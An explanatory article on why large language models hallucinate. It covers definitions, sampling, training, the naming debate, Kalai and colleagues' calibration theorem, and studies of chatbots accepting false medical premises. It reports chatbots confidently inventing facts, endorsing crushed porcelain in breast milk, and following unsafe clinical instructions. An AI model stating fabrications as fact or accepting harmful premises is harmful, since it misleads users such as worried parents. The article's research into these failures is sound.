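# Hallucination in large language models: why they state false facts with confidence, and why some tasks invite it more than others

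## What counts as a hallucination, and how a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They sometimes write false statements that read just like the rest of their text, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues open *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) with an example. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?"

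The answer from ChatGPT, running GPT-5, was that PGGB can mean different things in different contexts, and that "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" is one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer was that PGGB most commonly stands for the Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund, described as a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's answer began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, and Claude's has no word beginning with B. Kalai and colleagues give the answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain.

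The question has at least one other right answer. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino et al., 2024) describes genetics software called PanGenome Graph Builder, or PGGB. A well-informed person might therefore have asked which field the question came from, and anyone else could have said "I don't know". Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer, and none of the chatbots abstained.

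OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The word "plausible" excludes gibberish. Most researchers also take the term to mean that the model presents the statement as fact. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, insist that anyone who checks a model's claims should distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual tests for checking only whether an answer is correct, and so treating a confident error and a doubtful one alike. But a hedge has to concern the claim that may be false. ChatGPT's opening remark about context expressed doubt about which meaning the user wanted, but not about whether "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth"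 exists.

A false acronym does little harm. The same definition covers an answer that recommends crushed porcelain in infant feeding.

### From a question to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, including the user's question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the slightly longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

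p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". Many current models write out some working before the reply that the user sees, and some can search the web and add the results to the text. They generate both the working and the reply one token at a time, in the way just described.

The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it does not always choose the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Because of this randomness, the same question can get a different answer each time. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong.

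Consider two unfinished sentences. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", and a random draw will almost always produce it. After "PGGB stands for", a model whose training included little about PGGB has no such favourite. The pattern calls for a word beginning with P, and "Polynomial", "Perfect" and "Production" might all be possible. The software still draws one. Suppose it draws "Polynomial". That word is now part of the text that the model has to continue, and in text about polynomials, words like "Gaussian" and "Gradient" are much likelier than "Guild". A few draws later the screen shows a technical term that nobody has ever used. (This is a simplified picture: nobody has published the actual probabilities behind the three answers.)

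The probabilities come from training, and the longest stage is pretraining. Scott Alexander describes the steps in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It receives a piece of real text and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are often very good.

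At each step of training, the network receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the network trains only on examples of fluent language. It still learns many facts, because people often write "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and the network has to reproduce such patterns to predict their writing well.

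A model cannot predict other details from the pattern. Astral Codex Ten gives the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". A competent reader can tell that a surname comes next, but not which one. Even the smartest model can do little better than guess "Smith", the most common surname in the United States. A model is gap-filling when it replaces a missing detail with one that merely fits the pattern. The PGGB answers look like three cases of this.

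Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, which means that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% probability should be right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates the idea with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Kalai and colleagues explain that lowering the pretraining penalty pushes a model towards calibration, and they cite earlier tests that found related forms of it in pretrained models. The model may well spread its probability thinly over many expansions of PGGB, but the user sees only the words of the answer and not these probabilities.

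A model fresh from pretraining makes an awkward assistant because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore put it through post-training, in which they show it examples of good replies, have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. They can also teach it to abstain at this stage. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques have cut hallucination substantially, but post-training did not help the three chatbots in their example with PGGB.

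True and false sentences come out in the same tone because the same procedure writes both, and because tone is easy to learn. Encyclopedias, company websites and forum posts nearly all state what an abbreviation stands for without hedging. This form is so common in the training data that a model is likely to use it whatever expansion it gives. A token drawn at 95% probability looks the same in the output as one drawn at 5%. The answer will sound doubtful only if training has made words of doubt probable at that point in the text.

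### Neighbouring kinds of error

OpenAI's definition is based only on the finished sentence. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, instead defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. Under this definition, an answer can be false without being a hallucination.

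Bang and colleagues use a narrow definition, under which a false statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Many people have written that a goldfish forgets everything within a few seconds, so a model that repeats this is wrong but not hallucinating. They treat outdated facts in the same way. In their example, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 describes the Tokyo games of 2021, although by December 2024 the right answer was Paris. This model needs newer information, whereas a model that invents facts needs to learn when to abstain. That difference in remedy is the main practical argument for the narrow definition.

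Not everyone accepts this narrow definition. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* builds on a taxonomy that lists outdated knowledge as one cause of hallucination, alongside factual gaps and failures of reasoning. The definition is also hard to apply, since outsiders can seldom search a company's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing some questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and asking others about things that do not exist. In their illustration, a model is asked about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse and describes its "unique collections of novel" books. This is a hallucination under any definition because there is no such shop.

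A reasoning error is different again, because no fact is missing. "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" is false, and the model could get the right answer by counting the letters in the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of mistake to tokens, the chunks of words that a model receives, which are poorly suited to counting letters. They still call it a hallucination. Someone who cares only whether an answer is reliable can use the term the same way, but more knowledge of the world would not prevent the mistake.

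A lie requires the speaker to believe one thing and say another in order to mislead. A car dealer is lying if he knows that a car has been in a crash and tells the buyer that it hasn't. Nothing in the three PGGB answers suggests that the model had the right expansion available and held it back. Fiction that a user asks for is also different, because it is false but misleads no one. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, explicitly leaves "artistic or creative fiction" out of its category of fabricated facts. For example, if a user wants a story set in Freedonia, the invented country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, the model may call its capital Freedstadt, but giving that name in reply to a geography question is a hallucination.

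### Contradicting the text and contradicting the world

Research on hallucination in text began with tasks such as translation and summarising, where the model works from a document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues counted any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, and divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, gives the now standard version of this distinction. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In the survey's example, the source says that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, and it may be true. For example, a summary might correctly add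 that Merck makes the vaccine when the source does not name the maker.

A chatbot often has no document to work from, so the meaning of "extrinsic" has shifted. Bang and colleagues use it for output that is inconsistent with the training data. More commonly, people use the terms loosely, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text and extrinsic if it contradicts facts about the world. The PGGB answers are extrinsic under both definitions.

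An answer can be factually correct and still contradict the text the model was given. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the supplied text states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The date is correct, but the answer is an intrinsic hallucination because it departs from the text. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Someone checking a contract wants the date it states, even if that date is a misprint, while someone writing a history of Google wants the correct one.

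Liu and colleagues try to bring all of this under one definition. They ask whoever designs a test to specify a reference world W, meaning whatever is to count as true (a document, a database, the real world), and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. The output y then breaks down into the set of claims it makes, C(y). Given an input x, a function T marks each claim c as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if at least one claim comes out false:

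∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false, judged by W and P

One of their examples is a text that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The model has hallucinated if W is the text, but not if W is the real world. The definition leaves open which W is right but requires the designer of a test to specify one, and two tests that both report a "hallucination rate" may use different ones. The definition also applies regardless of why an answer is wrong, so the outdated Olympics answer, which Bang and colleagues do not count as a hallucination, is one here if W is the world of today. A claim that nobody can check is classed as unknown, so a figure for the population of Freedonia would not count as a hallucination, whereas *HAD* classes such unverifiable statements as fabrication.

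### How the word came into use

The word first described something useful. *Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) traces one line of its history to a 1985 thesis by Eric Mjolsness on fingerprint recognition. Mjolsness wanted to clean up smudged prints. He started with a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a stage he called hallucination, and then modified it so that a real print came out as a clean print close to the original. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade did something similar with faces. Their algorithm enlarged a coarse picture and deliberately filled gaps with pixels that fitted the pattern of a face, which they described as hallucinated.

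In text processing, "hallucination" was a criticism from the start. In a 1982 report that Pearson also discusses, John Irving Tait faulted an early program called FRUMP for the "hallucination of matches", because it would find in a text whatever it expected, regardless of the actual words. Tait thought such a program should probably abstain, giving no analysis and indicating that it could not process the text.

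Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, brought the word "hallucinate" to a wider technical audience in a 2015 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. He used it to describe how these networks, an older type, made up plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In 2018, researchers working with Google used it in a conference paper on machine translation to describe fluent translations unrelated to the original sentence. They worried that even occasional cases would make users lose trust in the system or leave them confident in a very wrong translation.

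Newspapers picked up the word "hallucination" after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Grammarphobia (2023), a blog about English usage, quotes *The New York Times* of 10 January 2023, which explained the term with the example of a chatbot that might report that Mark Twain's jumping frog could also talk. A reader had written to the blog to object that this was lying. Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year for 2023.

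### The dispute over the name

Each of the competing names implies a theory of what goes wrong. A person who hallucinates is in an abnormal state and perceives something that isn't there, so the word suggests that a model has a faulty view of the world and has temporarily stopped working normally. Neither suggestion fits the account above, in which the model has no view of any Production Guild to get wrong, and it produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy" by the same procedure that produces correct answers.

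"Confabulation", the term the journalist Benj Edwards recommended in 2023, comes from neurology. Patients with damaged memories sometimes fill the gaps with invented events, without meaning to deceive. The term implies that missing memory causes the error, which fits the PGGB case well. It fits intrinsic errors less well, because in those the model contradicts correct information in the supplied text.

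In a 2024 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". They take the term from Harry Frankfurt. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a bullshitter is someone who does not care how things really are, whether or not he deceives us about the facts or means to. Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to write convincing text and it cannot care about anything. Pearson reports a similar argument from Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, and likes that it treats true and false answers alike, as attempts to sound right.

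*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply published in Springer Nature Communities, objects that Frankfurt was describing agents and that a language model is not one. Hicks and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their weaker claim requires only a lack of concern for truth, which is trivially true of anything without intentions. But that claim is of little use for predicting when a model will be wrong. If a pretrained model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, they track the truth to some extent, and errors should be concentrated where the probabilities are low and spread out, a pattern that indifference to truth gives no reason to expect.

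Scott Alexander calls hallucinations "shameless guesses". He compares a model to a pupil taking an exam in which blanks score nothing and wrong answers carry no penalty. The pupil should always write something, even "John Smith" for the name of a treaty negotiator. People mostly refrain out of embarrassment, which models don't have. On his view, models guess by default, and he credits post-training when they stop. Alexander first meant to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", partly because of reports that a guessing model shows internal signs of deception. Friends talked him out of it because the model has no better answer to conceal.

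The exam comparison does not fully fit pretraining, because the network assigns a probability to every possible token instead of giving a single answer. Any probability it assigns to wrong tokens leaves less for the right one and raises the penalty, so pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. Single guesses come later, when the software picks a token to output or when a developer scores finished answers as simply right or wrong.

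Some researchers reject "hallucination", "confabulation", "bullshitting" and "guessing" alike because they all describe things that people do. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that "hallucination" humanises software and makes ordinary errors sound like charming quirks. Pearson adds that the word brings in ideas of perception, intention and consciousness that make the technology harder to understand. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed "undesirable output" instead. This term doesn't imply that software has a mind, but it also covers rude replies and broken code, so anyone counting false statements still needs a narrower term.

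## How a false premise becomes detailed advice about infant feeding

The question about PGGB was fair, but the chatbots invented their answers. Other questions, such as why a harmful thing is healthy, contain a false assumption, or false premise. A model that answers such a question as asked can only answer falsely.

A well-known example comes from *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, an article Gary Marcus wrote for Scientific American in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, warned that people who ask such systems why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may read that "porcelain can help to balance the nutritional content of the milk" and so give the infant what it needs to grow. Porcelain is fired clay, which does not nourish a baby, and sharp fragments could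 injure one.

Marcus only paraphrases the question and does not name the model that answered it. The same sentence appears in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, the essay he adapted into the article. In both, he adds that these systems are random, sensitive to context and periodically updated, so another attempt may produce a different answer. His example is good evidence that a chatbot could write this advice in 2022, but it doesn't show how often that happened or how a model responds in 2026.

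### From the question to the advice

Linguists call an assumption of this kind a presupposition. Someone who asks "Why is crushed porcelain good in breast milk?" takes the benefit for granted and asks only for the reason. Someone who answers "because it adds calcium" or "because it balances the nutrients" accepts the benefit too. To deny it, they would have to reject the premise and say that porcelain isn't good in breast milk.

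Writers seldom need to correct the premise of a question. Most people who ask why breast milk is good for babies, or why premature babies need extra iron, have the premise right, and the text after the question explains the benefit. A model trained on such text will tend to continue a "why" question with an explanation, even when the premise is false, as in a question about why porcelain is good for babies.

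The effect is easier to see with two possible kinds of reply. Let q be the question, E a reply that sets out to explain the benefit, and R a reply that sets out to reject the premise. Leaving other kinds of reply aside, the probability of a particular answer a is:

p(a | q) = p(E | q) × p(a | E, q) + p(R | q) × p(a | R, q)

If a is a list of porcelain's benefits, the second product is close to zero, because a reply that begins by rejecting the premise is unlikely to go on to list benefits. The chance of getting such a list then depends almost entirely on p(E | q), the probability that the reply starts as an explanation. The model's knowledge of porcelain helps only if it makes a rejection more likely. If, hypothetically, p(E | q) were 0.9, nine in ten users asking the same model the same question would receive false advice, and the tenth would receive a sensible warning. Post-training can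 lower p(E | q), although scoring that rewards guesses works against this.

Once the reply has started as an explanation, the model has to supply a reason, and it has plenty of suitable phrases to draw on because some additives do improve breast milk. For example, hospitals mix a product called fortifier into the milk they give some premature babies, to supply extra protein and minerals. The answer that Marcus quoted would be roughly true if it said "fortifier" instead of "porcelain".

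Marcus calls this sort of writing pastiche. In an earlier essay, *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, he argues that a model recombines phrases that people have written about real things, swaps in related words, and sometimes attaches a property to the wrong thing. His example is an answer claiming that the compact size of churros, a fried pastry, "allows for greater precision and control during surgery", which is true of some small instruments. Meta built Galactica for scientific writing and withdrew it after three days in November 2022. It similarly produced research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, according to *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* in The Next Web.

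Pastiche explains the wording of these answers, but ignorance does not seem to cause them. Readers who commented on Marcus's 2022 essay tried the churro example on ChatGPT. One told it that scientists had found churros to be perfect tools for home surgery and asked for an article with citations, which it wrote. When the reader then asked how plausible the article was, ChatGPT replied that churros are not sterile and that using them for surgery would be highly dangerous. Another reader asked directly whether a churro could serve as a surgical tool, and ChatGPT answered no.

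Unlike in the PGGB example, where the model apparently had no right answer to give, in these cases it could produce the right answer when the question left both answers open. A simple precaution may therefore be to ask a question that allows a plain "no", such as "Is it safe to add crushed porcelain to breast milk?", instead of "why is it good?"

One commenter argued that the churro article was a perfect response, since nobody had asked the model to judge whether the idea was realistic. That is fair when the request is for an article on an absurd theme, which is close to asking for fiction. The argument is much weaker for the porcelain question, which is worded like a sincere request for information. The wording alone doesn't show whether the question comes from a joker or an anxious parent, so it is safer to reject the premise, which would do a joker little harm and could spare a parent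 a great deal.

### Invented diseases and false discharge advice

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, measured how often models accept a false premise in an experiment published in August 2025. They wrote fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*. A model failed a case if it elaborated on the invented item as though it were real. The team tested six models on 300 cases, and Medical Economics (2025) reports failure rates from 50% to 82.7%.

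The researchers then repeated the test with a line added to the prompt cautioning that some of the information might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. For GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, it fell from 53% to 23%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, described the errors as cut "nearly in half", though the average rate fell by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half.

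The caution probably works the way the false premise does, by becoming part of the text that the model continues, but it makes expressions of doubt more likely. Its benefit is hard to judge from the percentages because every case in the experiment contained something invented, so a model that labelled everything doubtful would have scored perfectly. Doctors also need a model to recognise real diseases with strange names, so a fuller test would mix rare but genuine terms with the fakes and count mistakes on both.

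An invented disease also differs from the porcelain example because a model can detect it only by the absence of any information about it. Porcelain and breast milk are both familiar, and the false part is the claimed connection between them.

The group's next study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, comes closer to that situation. The researchers used real discharge notes, which are the instructions patients receive when they leave hospital. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each note. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note with the advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should soothe the symptoms with cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

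The team also used 140 health myths from online forums and short cases written for the study. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million runs, while Mount Sinai's announcement reports nine models and over a million prompts. In the basic version of the test, the models were instructed to identify incorrect or fabricated information, so they were looking for errors from the start, which a chatbot answering a parent usually is not. They still accepted roughly 32% of the false material. Study co-leader Girish Nadkarni told Reuters that the figure was almost 47% for the hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts (*Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026).

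Klang concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit doesn't establish this by itself, because the two sets contained different claims. A model may have learned rebuttals of popular health myths from the many web pages that debunk them, but there were no published rebuttals of the recommendations that two physicians made up for the study.

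Better evidence that wording matters comes from a part of the study that kept the claims the same and changed only the prompt. The researchers reframed each case around ten kinds of bad argument. When the user posed as a senior clinician who endorsed the claim, models accepted it more often. When the prompt appealed to popularity instead, they accepted it less often, in about one prompt in eight. The result about authority is worrying for parents, because "My doctor told me to add this to the milk" may make a model more likely to accept a false premise, even when the parent has misremembered what the doctor said.

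Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of them on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, and the worst model accepted 63.6%. However, one mid-sized model had the lowest practical rate of all. Another model's very low rate was misleading because it had declined to answer in the required format and had not consistently rejected the claims.

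Another Mount Sinai study, published in September 2026, tested cautionary reminders in models that had received an unsafe clinical instruction. The models had to choose between safe and harmful actions. Across 20 models with publicly available weights, reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). These percentages measure obedience to unsafe instructions, so they are not comparable with the rates for invented diseases. In both experiments, an added sentence reduced failures, but many remained.

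In the September study, the researchers also measured consistency by running the same case ten times under the same conditions. All ten responses fell into the same category in 80.4% of these groups, but some of the remaining groups included both safe and harmful answers. A parent who gets a sensible reply therefore can't assume that a friend who types the same words will get one too.

Relying on users to add a cautionary line also has a practical weakness, because a parent who asks a question with a false premise probably doesn't doubt the premise and so is unlikely to add a warning. Developers can also add one to the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation.

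### What researchers have measured on breastfeeding questions

Research on maternal and infant questions mostly concerns ordinary questions with sound premises. An early example is *CARE-MI* (2023), an expert-annotated Chinese-language benchmark for misinformation in long answers about maternity and infant care. Its developers acknowledged that they had not collected the most common questions from pregnant women and other users, and they expected the reference information to become less accurate as medicine changed. The models of 2023 are also long out of date, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest.

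Later studies started from questions that parents do ask. For *Evaluating AI-based breastfeeding chatbots*, a 2025 study, two doctors searched Google for frequently asked questions about breastfeeding and chose 50, half about the baby and half about the mother. They put the questions to ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini and Copilot. The answers were generally reliable and of high quality, but they required a fairly high level of education to read.

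In *Benchmarking AI Chatbots for Maternal Lactation Support*, Özer Aslan and Aslan (2025) scored 20 answers about milk supply from each of three chatbots. Two clinicians compared each answer with guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and gave it two points for full agreement, one for partial accuracy and none if it was inaccurate. Out of a possible 40 points, ChatGPT-4o earned 38, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36 and Copilot 33. Copilot lost seven points, so between four and seven of its 20 answers did not fully agree with the guidelines.

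One of Copilot's lapses came when it was asked whether lactation teas and cookies work. It didn't mention the lack of strong evidence for them and gave no safety warnings. The lapse as described involves no invented fact, but it could still leave a mother with too much faith in an unproven remedy. Özer Aslan and Aslan also call hallucination a critical risk in this field, but they base that warning on other research. Their own experiment scored agreement with guidelines and did not count hallucinations separately.

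The most recent of these studies, *In the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kkirgia, Magklara and colleagues, 2026), used answers that ChatGPT and Gemini generated in July 2026. Five of the questions were standard ones from a Greek child-health institute, and five came from calls to a hospital's breastfeeding helpline. Three professors of paediatrics compared the chatbots' answers with the institute's answers and with what the helpline staff had done. On the standard questions, both chatbots were broadly consistent with the institute and often added practical suggestions and signs that a baby needs medical attention. They fell short of the helpline on matters such as examining the baby, consulting medical records and noticing distress in a caller's voice.

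The study had no numerical scores, so it gives no error rate. Gemini may also have looked things up, because the researchers had not switched off its built-in search. The callers' questions came from real concerns about feeding, so the answers are a poor guide to how the same chatbots would respond to a false premise.

A June 2026 study, *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, measured hallucination rates on a different subject, using 33 parents' questions about anaesthesia for children. Gemini's answers contained no hallucinations, Copilot's had one, ChatGPT's two, and DeepSeek's and Perplexity's three each, so the rates ranged from 0% to 9%. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity also gave one unsafe answer each. The Mount Sinai team found failure rates above 50% when it planted an invented term in every case. The two experiments used different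 models and definitions, so their rates are not directly comparable. Even so, a chatbot's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that it will do well on questions that contain a mistake.

Some newer tests include both kinds. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that does not exist. They object to the usual practice of counting all hallucinations equally, because a dentist who trusts an invented treatment protocol may act quite differently from one who trusts an invented citation. By the same reasoning, the porcelain answer is far more serious than a wrong expansion of PGGB.

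A leading model of late 2026 would probably reject the porcelain question, though this is an inference and not a test result. Even the ChatGPT of 2022 could dismiss churro surgery when a user asked about it directly, and in the February 2026 study the larger models accepted fewer false claims. Rejecting the porcelain question would not prove much, because Marcus's example has been online since 2022 and a model may have learned the correct response to it. A new premise that sounds reasonable would be a better test.

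### Why a parent may miss the error, and what a good answer does

Few adults would add porcelain to a baby's milk on a chatbot's advice, but a parent might realistically ask, "How much water should I give my three-week-old between feeds in hot weather?" The question sounds responsible, but it assumes that the baby needs water, which is false for a breastfed baby. As Kkirgia and colleagues note, the WHO and UNICEF advise giving breast milk alone for the first six months, with no other liquids, including water. A reply that gave an amount and a schedule would look like careful advice even though it relied on the false premise.

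The parent in this example already believes the premise, so the answer only has to supply details. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a paper from October 2026, points out that language models often add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language to false health claims, which makes them seem more plausible and easier to remember. The bare claim "Porcelain is good in breast milk" is hard to believe, but "It balances the nutritional content" gives a reason for it, in words that a parent may have read on a tin of formula.

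A mother who has received a dozen sound answers from a chatbot about sore nipples and night feeds has good reason to trust the next one, which comes in the same tone even if it is wrong. Özer Aslan and Aslan add that chatbots don't convey how uncertain their answers are, and that the people receiving them may be under emotional strain after a birth. A mistake can also do physical harm before anyone notices it, as it did to a man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about table salt.

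A good answer to the question about water rejects the premise in its first sentence. A three-week-old breastfed baby should not have water, even in hot weather, because breast milk supplies the fluid it needs. The correction should come first because a tired parent may read no further, and because a model is unlikely to recommend an amount of water after writing that the baby should have none.

The parent is still worried about whether the baby is getting enough to drink, so a good answer also suggests offering the breast more often in the heat and explains what signs to look for. When Kkirgia and colleagues asked about milk supply, both chatbots listed useful signs, including weight gain and the number of wet nappies. For a sleepy newborn, both recommended medical help if the baby remained lethargic or hard to wake. The reply to the porcelain question should likewise start with a clear "no",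 tell the parent to get medical advice at once if the baby has already swallowed some, and then address the likely fear that the milk is not nourishing enough.

Models can also go wrong by rejecting true premises. A parent might ask, "Why does my baby need vitamin D drops if breast milk is the best food?" Health authorities in many countries recommend the drops for breastfed babies, though the question may look as if it rests on a false premise. A model that had only learned to contradict surprising claims about breast milk would give this parent bad advice.

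## Why facts that appear once in training data get invented

A model usually has no information to draw on when asked for the birthday of a little-known person. By contrast, a model that praises porcelain in breast milk may well have the right answer available, and may give it if asked a better question. In a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

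The same model would hardly ever misspell "January". In the final version of the paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns. Spelling follows rules and habits that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them from some sentences and apply them in others. But learning a million birthdays wouldn't help a model work out Kalai's, because birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text doesn't contain that date, the model can only guess it or leave it out.

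Models pick up some falsehoods from the internet, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. This needs proof because some possible models never make a mistake. A model could answer everything with "I don't know", copy out a training document at random, or, given unlimited true text, learn to match it perfectly. They therefore have to show why pretraining on a large but limited amount of text doesn't lead to models like these.

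### Judging a statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at writing valid statements. This is useful because researchers have learned a lot over decades about what causes errors of judgement, or misclassification.

The plausible statements of some kind, such as every sentence that gives a person on a certain list a date of birth, can be divided into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, containing |V| and |E| statements. The "is it valid?" problem is to sort valid statements from errors in a test. Half the test statements come from the same source as the training data, and are therefore valid. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely. The share of mistakes is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for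 "is it valid?", and guessing by coin toss would give an average of 0.5.

A language model can do this sorting without any extra training, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and otherwise to reject it. The theorem then relates the model's mistakes in sorting to its mistakes in writing:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

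Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). The symbol δ (delta) measures miscalibration over all the statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model writes one of these statements and how often one of them occurs in the source of the training data.

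Suppose, for example, that the source mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the training data includes only 80 of them. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A calibrated model gives each of the 80 birthdays in its training data a probability of 1/100. For each of the other 20 people it has a name but no date, so it spreads 1/100 evenly over the 365 dates, giving each statement a probability of 1/36,500. This is just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the rule rejects every statement about these people, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.1.

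With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.1 − 100/36,400, or about 0.197. A fifth of the model's statements are about one of the 20 people, and it gets the date wrong in 364 out of 365 of those, so its real error rate is slightly higher than the bound, at about 0.199.

The proof deals separately with statements above and below the threshold. Above it, the sorting mistakes are false statements that the rule accepts. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half the test and are all equally likely. The model writes each one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high, so these statements add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

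Below the threshold, the sorting mistakes are true statements that the rule rejects. Valid statements make up half the test, so doubling the share of the test that these mistakes occupy gives their share of the source. A calibrated model writes below-threshold statements at a rate within δ of that share. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output below the threshold, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of its below-threshold output is false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

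### Why good prediction leads to false statements

A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated, which makes δ large and lowers the bound. In the example with 100 people, suppose a model writes only about the 80 whose birthdays it has, giving each a probability of 1/80. It never makes a mistake, but statements that make up 80% of the source make up 100% of its output, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero.

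It is also a poor predictor. New text from the same source will eventually mention one of the 20 missing birthdays, to which this model gives a probability of zero, making the penalty of −log p infinite. A model that spreads some probability over all 365 dates gets a much smaller penalty. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, illustrates the conflict with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is helpful whether or not the sentence is true. But if a model uses the same probabilities to write sentences like this from scratch, nearly all of them will be false.

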